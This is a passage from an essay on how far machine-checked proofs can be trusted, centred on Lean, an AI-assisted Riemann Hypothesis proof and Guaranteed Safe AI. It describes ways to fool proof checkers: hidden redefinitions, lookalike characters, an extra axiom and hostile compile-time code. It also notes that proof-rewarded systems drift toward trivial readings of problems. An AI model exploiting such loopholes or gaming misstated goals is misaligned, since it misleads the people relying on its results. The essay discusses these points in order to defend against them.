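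Nobody has reported such an attack on Lean, but ordinary faults below the kernel are well documented. The overflowing counter in the table was a fault in the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. An attacker could exploit the fault on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean also relies on a library called GMP for arithmetic with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's Linux releases used one of these versions until August 2026.

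Independent checking also helps guard against faults in compilers, runtimes and processors. People can compile the same checker with unrelated compilers and run it on different processors, and nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime. Pollack thinks it unlikely that a computer fault would make a checker accept a wrong proof, and not credible that independent machines would make the same mistake.

Pollack concedes one philosophical difference from ordinary mathematics. A reader who follows a written proof relies on their own understanding, but one who accepts a computer's result also relies on the physics that engineers use to predict how circuits will behave. The reader's brain is a physical object too, and it makes far more mistakes than a processor. He remarks that we demand more justification for indirect beliefs than for direct ones.

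### Proofs of the wrong statement

All of these remedies leave open whether the formal statement says what people think it says. Suppose a student wants to prove something about infinite sequences of positive numbers in which every term is smaller than the one before, such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on. In the formal version, the student writes that the terms are natural numbers. No infinite sequence of natural numbers can keep decreasing, because it would run out of numbers. The theorem's hypothesis therefore never holds, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion at all about such sequences. A shorter theorem has the same defect more openly:

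```
theorem wrong (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : 1 = 2 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

This proves only that 1 would equal 2 if some natural number were less than 0, which is true because no natural number is. A good safeguard is to also require a proof that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses. Nobody could supply one for the student's theorem, and the attempt would expose the mistake.

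A statement can also go wrong because a familiar symbol has an unfamiliar definition. In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib defines x/0 as 0. This causes no contradiction, because the rule that (a/b) × b = a applies only when b is not 0. But it changes the meaning of some statements. The equation 1/x = 0, which ordinarily has no solution, has the solution x = 0 in Mathlib. Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar convention, so 2 − 3 is 0.

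The convention is harmless to people who know about it, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that someone who wants to deceive could redefine a term deep inside a long file, where a referee is unlikely to look, or use a character that looks identical to another. Comparator prevents this by requiring the submitted definitions to match the trusted ones.

But it can't make up for a badly posed challenge. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to determine whether the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. The solver has to fill in a proposition and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The person who set the challenge expects "true" or "false", but a solver could fill in the hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir tells users that somebody or something else must check every answer to such a challenge.

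### How often translation changes the meaning

An AI system has already proved a misstated problem by accident. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. One case of the problem is to determine whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it.

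Mathematicians soon noticed that Aristotle had solved an easier problem than the one people cared about. Tao pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. The easier wording lets 1 count as a power of every number, and these extra 1s help fill the gaps between larger sums. Lean had checked the proof correctly, but the formal statement was based on an English text that contained the mistake. Comparing the two would not have revealed it, because finding it required knowing what Erdős meant.

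Larger studies have measured how often translation goes wrong. In *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), language models translated mathematical problems into Lean. Other models then compared the meaning of each translation with the original, and an automatic prover removed statements whose negation it could prove. Human experts reviewed the translations that passed these filters and rejected about 28% of them. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used expert annotations to check existing translations and found that human experts had also changed the meaning in up to 38.5% of cases.

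These figures describe statements before anyone has tried to prove them. The share of wrong statements among those with proofs may be higher, because a mistake often makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose that 72 of 100 translations are faithful, and that a system can prove 10% of the faithful ones and half of the others. It will produce about 7 proofs of the intended statements and 14 proofs of wrong ones, so about two-thirds of its accepted proofs will be of wrong statements, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly.

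In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in proofs written in English. They graded 200 answers to Erdős problems listed as open and judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on a reading that made the problem trivial or missed its point. The rate for formal statements may differ, since these answers involved no translation into Lean, but any system rewarded for finding proofs is under the same pressure towards easy readings.

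Lean can help people find these mistakes. If two people translate a problem separately, a proof that their statements are equivalent shows that they understood it the same way. People can also test a definition by proving simple facts that should follow from it. Neither method would have helped with problem 124 if both translators had worked from the same incomplete sentence.

### How much people have to read

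According to Pollack, once a trusted checker has accepted a proof, the reader still needs to examine the axioms, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The reader doesn't need to read any lemma, or any definition that appears only in the proof, because a mistake there would either make the proof fail or make no difference to the result.

| What people have to judge | How much there is to read | How often |
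|---|---|---|
| The statement | Usually a few lines | For every theorem |
| The definitions it uses | From almost nothing to a whole theory | Once for each definition |
| The axioms | Three names, if the proof uses only the standard ones | The list for every theorem, and each axiom once |
| The kernel's code | Under 500 lines for HOL Light, and more for Lean | Once for each version |
| The consistency of the logic | The rules and a proof about them | Once for each logic |
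| The compiler and hardware | Too much for one person, who has to rely on tests and on agreement between machines | For each system |

Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable case. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof has 13 million lines, and a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is longer still. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
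```

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that, for every n from 3 upwards, no three nonzero natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. To understand the formal statement, a reader has to know what natural numbers, addition and powers are, and thousands of people have already used Mathlib's definitions of them. Even a one-line statement needs care, though, because this one would be false without the conditions that exclude 0, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

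Other theorems use concepts that take much longer to define. Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot devoted an entire project to defining perfectoid spaces, a kind of geometric object, in Lean. To understand a theorem about these spaces, readers have to understand that chain of definitions or trust people who do. Mathematicians can share the work of checking a definition when it belongs to a library that many of them use, because anyone who proves something with it may notice unexpected consequences. When an AI system writes a definition for a single theorem, nobody else has used it, so readers have to examine it from scratch.

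## Whether a proof that nobody has read can be accepted

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written by hand, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody has read it all. Reading one line a second without sleep would take about 200 days, and a reader who misjudged only one line in a million would still make about 17 mistakes. Anyone who accepts the proof today must do so without following the argument.

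The Riemann zeta function takes any complex number except 1 and returns a complex number. A complex number is a point in a plane, and its real part is its horizontal coordinate. The points where the function is zero control how evenly the prime numbers spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

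### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted the Lean code and a four-page note, but no ordinary paper. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that the note lists 20 steps dated from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the direction of the work. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers, but his method relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge's substitute is a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the length as √X steps for a sum of length X over the primes.

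Few readers could check such a summary, and Alpöge does not vouch for all of it. In a footnote he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. He expects the Lean code to settle any doubt. Knuth wrote a readable proof that Lean then confirmed, but here the English account is the least reliable part of the evidence.

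The note also mentions a written draft of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that the number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Several news outlets reported it as the draft's actual length. Alpöge has not published the draft, so nobody else can check its length.

### How outsiders checked it

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in the proof's favour. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints the statement in full.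 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and published a log of them.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and dozens of other people also compiled the library. This rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects. It does not show which theorem the files prove, and an unfinished proof also compiles if its gaps are marked with `sorry`.

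Alpöge did not write the formal statement himself. He used one that was already in Mathlib, the product of a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Written out, it fits on one line:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Lean, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean's version has to return some value. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and the project that produced it also proved a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would probably have exposed any serious mistake in the definitions.

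To check that Alpöge's files prove this statement and not an easier one, the communities wrote a short file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. The statement exactly matched his theorem in two separate tools, comparator and the comparison mode of a checker called con-leche. Sutherland used con-leche to compare five theorems in all. Some extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but they do not cover the wider families for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

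The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody left a gap with `sorry` or added the hypothesis as an axiom. This also rules out the trick that Trail of Bits used in its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because that trick needed a fourth axiom. It worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a hostile one might interfere with the check. The verifiers therefore exported the proof to a file of plain data, with nothing in it to run. The file is 61,570,595,788 bytes long. An independent rebuild on an isolated machine with no network connection produced the same file, byte for byte, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Five checkers then went through the proof, either from this file or module by module (each of the 175,187 files is one module):

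| Checker | What it read | Result by 22 November | Does it have a soundness proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Modules and export | Accepted every module; Sutherland's run on the full export was unfinished | No |
| Nanoda | Export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds | No |
| Con-leche | Export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds | Yes |
| Con-ron | Export | Accepted | Yes |
| Lean4Lean | Modules | Accepted every module | Only for parts of it |

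The con-ron result comes from the joint statement. The communities also listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's run was still going a day later. Five modules at first reached Lean4Lean's computation limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

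A soundness proof shows that a checker cannot accept a false proof. ENTER.CO says that nanoda has one, but the joint statement says that only con-leche and con-ron do. Both soundness proofs assume that the axioms of set theory are consistent. If they are, a hidden contradiction in Lean's logic cannot explain why these two checkers accepted the proof. The official kernel and nanoda had both accepted a false proof in August, so their agreement alone would have been weaker evidence. People still have to trust whatever checked the soundness proofs, and the machines that ran the checkers.

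The announcement came in the week of Anthropic's stock market flotation, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A layperson applying Goldman's tests should be wary of experts with so much to gain. But nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the result, because outsiders could run every check themselves.

### Near-certainty without understanding

While others were still checking the code, the Fields medallist James Maynard put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent", according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* His reservation was that a proof in Lean may not prove what people want it to. The comparison with Mathlib's statement addressed that worry a day after the release. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", and Sutherland put the chance of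 a problem at approximately zero, according to Xataka.

The referees who spent years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture were also 99% certain, but they had no practical way to become more certain. Anyone who doubts Alpöge's proof can write another checker and run it on the same file.

Confidence in the hypothesis should be even higher than confidence in the proof, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Suppose someone is 98% sure that the proof is correct, and would be 90% sure of the hypothesis if the proof turned out to be faulty. Their confidence in the hypothesis should be 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 99.8%. For many mathematicians, then, the discovery of a way to prove the hypothesis was bigger news than its truth, but they cannot yet follow the method.

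Litt added that no human understands the proof yet. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. None of these objections is to the proof's correctness.

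Buzzard had made a related complaint about the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude completed in August. He compiled the code himself but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic says people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem in that project. But mathematicians had understood a proof of it since the 1990s, so the formal version could add certainty but hardly any insight. His complaint doesn't carry over directly to the Riemann proof, which has no earlier human version and, according to the joint statement, contains new ideas, though mathematicians still have to find out what they are.

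### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, turn this complaint into a claim about what a proof is. They propose that a proof must give people insight and understanding, which they say AI's "proofs" have not done. Proofs command a consensus that evidence in the empirical sciences cannot, which De Toffoli and Duede attribute to proofs giving people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians do trust one another's results outside their own fields, but any of them could in principle check a proof alone. A proof can only give people such reasons if it is shareable, so that mathematicians can pass its ideas on, and intelligible, so that they can grasp them.

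They know the standard view that a written proof is convincing because someone could turn it into a formal one, and they accept that many mathematicians regard formal proof as the ideal. They suggest that this ideal made sense while formal proofs were rare and came after proofs that people already understood. Now that AI systems produce formal proofs in bulk, mathematicians may find that they always wanted something else from proofs.

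The weak point is the assumption that checking a proof for oneself requires understanding it. Nobody can check 17 million lines by reading them, but anyone with a large enough computer can check them with nanoda. That person relies on nanoda's programmers and the computer, but doesn't have to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for anything. Tymoczko's Martian, Simon, only reported that he had checked his results, whereas Alpöge published everything a sceptic needs to repeat the check. A mathematician who cites a theorem from an unfamiliar field may rely more on other people's word than someone who runs the checkers does.

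De Toffoli and Duede can reply that running a program is like consulting an instrument. The user learns that the theorem holds, but gets no reason that they could explain to a colleague or apply to another problem. This describes well what the checkers leave out, but it shows only that acceptance by a checker lacks something valuable, not that the file isn't a proof.

Both views can be tested against a rival manuscript. On the day of Alpöge's release, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, made public an incomplete proof of the hypothesis, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. It takes a completely different approach and runs to more than 900 pages, which people can read but nobody has finished checking. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. Masullo himself said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for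 submission", according to Off the Kuff. Alpöge's files have passed every completed check, but nobody can explain them.

If the draft turns out to have a gap that nobody can fill, De Toffoli and Duede would presumably agree that it was never a proof, however much readers had learned from it. On their account, then, a proof's steps must be correct as well as intelligible. Readers still have to establish that the steps in Masullo's draft are correct. The checkers have already verified the steps in Alpöge's files to a higher standard than referees usually reach. The two sides disagree about whether correctness is enough.

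### Truth, knowledge and the word "proof"

Few of the critics doubt the result, though their language can suggest that they do. Even De Toffoli and Duede, who warn that formal proof does not remove every risk of error, argue mainly about what the Lean files fail to provide, not about any suspected mistake.

It is more debatable whether anybody knows that the hypothesis is true. Reliabilists can say that mathematicians know it, because a reliable process produced their belief. Hardwig's account of expertise is harder to apply. His patient trusts a doctor who has the evidence for the diagnosis, but here the chain of trust ends with people who have good evidence about the checkers and have not followed the argument themselves. On the standard view, these people are still in a strong position, because they have the formal proof on disk, while a reader who accepts an ordinary written proof only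 infers that a formal one could exist.

Everyone agrees that nobody knows why the hypothesis is true. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it, and thinks that understanding it could lead to new conjectures and new fields, according to HeadTopics. Someone can agree with Saha and still be certain that the hypothesis is true.

Many theorems in number theory, and some in computing, have been proved only on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. If such a theorem needs only the version for Dirichlet L-functions, Lean can combine it with Alpöge's proof and remove the condition by modus ponens. Mathematicians who trust the checkers should then believe the theorem outright. Those who follow De Toffoli and Duede could believe it too, while denying that anyone has proved it. The two groups would rely on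 the same statements but disagree about what to print in a journal. Theorems that need the wider conjectures would remain conditional for both groups.

Some of the dispute is about conduct, which even a perfect check of the proof could not resolve. Conrad objects that Alpöge released the proof too early, and De Toffoli and Duede report complaints that AI companies announce results before the community has reviewed them. They cite the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines from June 2026 under which researchers should follow open science and "affirm the humanity of authorship".

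### The Clay Institute's conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least a two-year wait after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November, the day after the joint statement, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

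These conditions suit written proofs. Publication puts a proof in front of readers, and the wait gives them time to find a flaw like the one in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A Lean library on a personal website may not count as a publication, in which case the two years have not begun. For a formal proof, the wait would instead give people time to find bugs in the checker. People rechecked Alpöge's files within a day, but they may take much longer to discover a bug in a checker. Once they fix it, they can run the corrected checker on the same export.

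General acceptance is harder to interpret. The proof may already be close to meeting this requirement if it means that mathematicians believe the result, but it is far from meeting it if they must also have followed the argument. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". By December he had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, according to IBTimes Australia.

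### Unread proofs that no program has checked

A proof that nobody has read may still have been checked by Lean, but 419 of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came without a Lean proof of their main results. If no expert has read one of these either, it has had no independent check, and a reader who accepts it is trusting the system that wrote it. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the sign error behind the three withdrawals, so the mistake could not have spread.

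The manuscripts with Lean proofs are in a better position, but not necessarily one as good as Alpöge's. Experts had agreed on Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before he used it, and the problem's fame brought dozens of volunteers within a day. Mathlib usually has no vetted statement of a less famous result. People who can judge whether a new statement means what it should are much scarcer than computing time, since Nanoda took less than half an hour to check the largest Lean proof anyone had released.

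Reading a proof can also lead to a better one. The October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Within weeks, Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A proof that short is far easier for others to check, so understanding can make human judgement more reliable as well as more satisfying.

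### What could still change the verdict

The claim that the hypothesis is true could still be refuted. If anyone rigorously computed a single zero that broke the rule, every checker in the table would have accepted a false theorem, including two that have soundness proofs. A checker written by people with no connection to the others could also reject the export. If Masullo completes his proof and it survives scrutiny, it would support the same conclusion without using Lean or Claude.

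What mathematicians do with Alpöge's proof will show whether people can understand it. Rubinstein has already circulated a draft explanation of its methods, and Saha expects mathematicians to reduce the argument to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider version of the hypothesis. If other mathematicians could carry out that extension and explain each step to their colleagues, De Toffoli and Duede would have the kind of proof they ask for. That proof might be a newly written one, and the 17 million lines could stay unread.

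## How much reasoning can be formalised

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about numbers, so a formal proof can settle it. People also want AI systems to argue that a drug is safe, that a bridge will hold or that another AI system will behave as intended. A checker can verify the inferences in such an argument, but somebody still has to decide whether its premises are true of the drug, bridge or system.

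### Firm steps, soft steps and premises

Some defenders of human judgement want people to do as little of the judging as possible. An AI system would write programs and prove, using only firm steps, that the programs have certain properties. The argument that these properties amount to the behaviour people want would then rely on a few soft steps, which are plausible but not proved. The defenders suggest that an argument about how a proposed AI system would behave might be more than 99.9% firm, though they consider how far firm reasoning can reach an open question.

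Informal arguments, like long written proofs, become less reliable as they get longer. If an argument has 200 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 13%. Suppose a program has checked all but three steps of a 3,000-step argument, so 99.9% of its steps are checked. If each unchecked step has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9³, or about 73%, ignoring the small chance of a fault in the checker.

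| Argument | Unchecked steps | Chance that each is right | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 informal steps | 200 | 99% | 13% |
| 3,000 steps, 99.9% firm | 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 30,000 steps, 99.9% firm | 30 | 90% | 4% |
| 3,000 steps, 99.9% firm | 3 | 99% | 97% |

Formalisation removes the errors that build up over thousands of small inferences. The reliability of the whole argument then depends on how many steps can't be formalised and how reliable each of them is, so the percentage of steps that can be formalised is a poor measure by itself.

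With only a few soft steps, the estimate also depends less on assuming that errors are independent. Three steps that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have at most a 30% chance of including an error, so the argument holds at least 70% of the time however the errors are related. The same calculation gives no guarantee for 200 steps that are each 99% likely to be right, because their chances of error add up to 200%.

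Anyone can make an argument firmer by turning a soft step into a premise. Take the soft step in "This program passed 1,000 tests, so it is safe". If we add the premise that every program that passes these tests is safe, the conclusion follows by modus ponens and the argument is completely firm, but the new premise is as doubtful as the old step. The defenders recommend conditional conclusions of this kind, such as "if we use these principles for updating beliefs, then b follows from a". Writing the assumption down lets people argue about it but doesn't make it more likely to be true. We should therefore count uncertain premises along with soft steps in the arithmetic.

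### A checked proof that God exists

Kurt Gödel's ontological argument has no soft steps at all. Ontological arguments try to establish that God exists from concepts alone, without observations. In 1970 Gödel showed a sketch of his to the logician Dana Scott, who presented a slightly different version at a seminar in Princeton. The argument leaves one term undefined, "positive property", which roughly means a property that a perfect being should have. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Scott's version has five axioms:

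- A1: For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- A2: Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- A3: Being God-like is positive.
- A4: Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- A5: Necessary existence is positive.

The proof first shows that for every positive property, something could have it. If nothing could have a positive property, that property would necessarily imply every other, because there could be no exceptions. By A2, every property would then be positive, which contradicts A1. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being could exist.

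The rest of the proof uses the idea of an essence, which is a property a thing has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A1 and A4 make being God-like an essence of any God-like being. Something has necessary existence if each of its essences must belong to something, and by A5 a God-like being has necessary existence. So if a God-like being could exist, it could be necessary that one exists. In the logic Gödel used, whatever could be necessary is necessary, so a God-like being exists.

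Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, reported that automatic provers had proved the theorems in Scott's version of Gödel's argument. They also rebuilt the argument step by step in two proof assistants, Coq and Isabelle, and used the program Nitpick to confirm that the axioms are consistent. Commentators had disagreed about whether the argument needs S5, a strong modal logic (a logic of possibility and necessity), and the provers showed that a weaker one is enough.

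Gödel's own manuscript has a worse flaw, because its axioms contradict each other. His definition of an essence doesn't require the thing to have the property. Consider the empty property, which nothing can have. It necessarily implies every property, so on Gödel's definition it is an essence of every object. An object with necessary existence would need something to have the empty property, which is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence. But Gödel's axioms imply that something can, because they make necessary existence a positive property and every positive property must be possible.

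The prover Leo-II found this contradiction in 2013, more than 40 years after Gödel wrote the manuscript. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that they took a long time to understand the prover's refutation. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) acknowledge in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that the philosopher Robert Adams had already noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, and that unwelcome conclusions followed. Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction.

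Checking can thus test premises for consistency, and it can also reveal consequences that nobody had in mind. Scott's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result called modal collapse. On these axioms, if it rained in Vienna this morning, it had to rain. Anyone who thinks some things could have been otherwise must reject an axiom or the logic. Benzmüller and Scott suspect that Gödel welcomed this consequence. Other philosophers changed the axioms to avoid it, and provers have verified two of their versions as well.

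No prover can determine which set of axioms is true. Benzmüller's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* illustrates this with a simpler version of Gödel's ontological argument. This version has three axioms: the empty property is not positive, anything that a positive property implies is positive, and being God-like is positive. If no God-like being existed, being God-like would imply the empty property, which would then have to be positive. This contradicts the first axiom, so a God-like being exists. But the first two axioms imply that every positive property belongs to something, so anyone who doubts that God exists has the same reason to doubt the third. Benzmüller and Scott also show that if the axioms describe negative properties instead, they imply that an evil being must exist, though this being has the same properties as Gödel's God.

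Some disputes about the argument continue even though the proofs are machine-checked. In 2026 Odifreddi and Gomes argued that modal collapse is unavoidable if the positive properties form an ultrafilter (roughly, a consistent collection that contains exactly one of each property and its negation) and God generates it. In *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026), Benzmüller answered with a counterexample involving two possible worlds and one individual. In each world, the positive properties are exactly those the individual has there, and they form an ultrafilter. But the individual has different properties in the two worlds, so not everything true is necessary.

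The counterexample drops A4, which requires positive properties to stay positive in every possible world. Benzmüller says the remaining disagreement is whether this requirement counts as part of the ultrafilter structure. He also concedes that if Odifreddi and Gomes meant to explain the collapse, no formal counterexample could refute their explanation. Isabelle verified that his model has the properties he describes, but people have to decide whether the model addresses the claim Odifreddi and Gomes meant to make. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had already written in the 2013 announcement that discussing the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

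### What the seL4 proof assumes

People can test premises about a computer more easily than premises about God. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use the processor and memory. Its developers proved in Isabelle that its code, written in the language C, does what a formal specification says. On some processors they extended the proof to the machine instructions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the results to apply to a real computer:

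| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | The proof leaves out about 340 lines on ARM processors |
| The boot code starts the kernel in the right state | The proof leaves out about 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | It may be faulty, overheated or tampered with |
| Caches and similar hardware do not affect the kernel's behaviour | The assembly code may manage them wrongly |
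| The kernel's own use of memory follows a standard pattern | People worked out the necessary conditions and may have missed one |
| Devices that can write directly to memory behave properly | A faulty driver could let a device overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every way in which secrets could leak | It does not include timing |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that one program can't learn another's secrets, and the developers say they know it is false. A program might still work out a secret from how long certain operations take. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the leaks that the model represents. A buyer who knew only that seL4 had been "proved secure" could easily believe, wrongly, that the proof rules out timing leaks too.

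The developers also assume that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. They say their other assumptions are much more likely to cause problems. A list like this is still much better than having to trust thousands of lines of code, because experts can examine each assumption separately.

The list of assumptions can also get shorter. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct, but the developers have since removed this assumption on some processors by verifying the compiler's output. They had also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. But they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to test these by other means. For example, if a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory, the theorem no longer describes what the computer will do.

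Even if every assumption holds, the specification may leave out something that users want. This problem resembles misformalisation in mathematics, but users' needs are usually harder to write down than a theorem. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick of the seL4 project warns that someone who downloads seL4 may have chosen a configuration that the proof doesn't cover, and that a verified kernel does not make the rest of the system safe.

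### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proofs about what advanced AI systems will do in the world. One of them, Nora Ammann, summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A world model describes what would happen as a result of each output from the AI system.
- A safety specification describes the outcomes that people are willing to accept.
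- A verifier checks that, according to the model, an output satisfies the specification.

The AI system acts only through this arrangement. For instance, if it proposed a new setting for a chemical plant, the verifier would have to show, before the change took effect, that the temperature would stay below a limit. Ordinary testing can't give this assurance because nobody can try every input in every situation.

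Andrew Dickson, the main critic of the proposal, points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about a model is only as good as the model. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification ruled out certain bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

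Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence could never harm anyone, he says, we would need to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate measurements of the body's starting state. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

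The specification can also be hard to formalise. A rule that a chatbot must never spread misinformation would need a definition of misinformation that nobody has, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. A verifier could prove that an answer satisfies some definition, but people would have to judge whether that definition captures what they mean by misinformation.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposals are narrower than he suggests. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That makes the proof much more realistic, but somebody still has to decide which sequences to list, and the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought of. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't promise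 a failure rate of zero, contrary to Dickson's claim.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be useful without being exact. If a model predicts only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees, and the real temperature is 31, the model is imprecise but correct, and a proof based on it still holds. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. It also needs less information about the starting state, since it can cover a range of possibilities.

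This answers part of Dickson's objection about detail. However, the more possibilities a model allows, the harder it is to prove anything safe. A model of human psychology that allowed a person to do anything after reading a message would be sound, but no message would be provably safe. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A useful overapproximation would have to exclude some human reactions, and the evidence for excluding them would come from psychology rather than logic.

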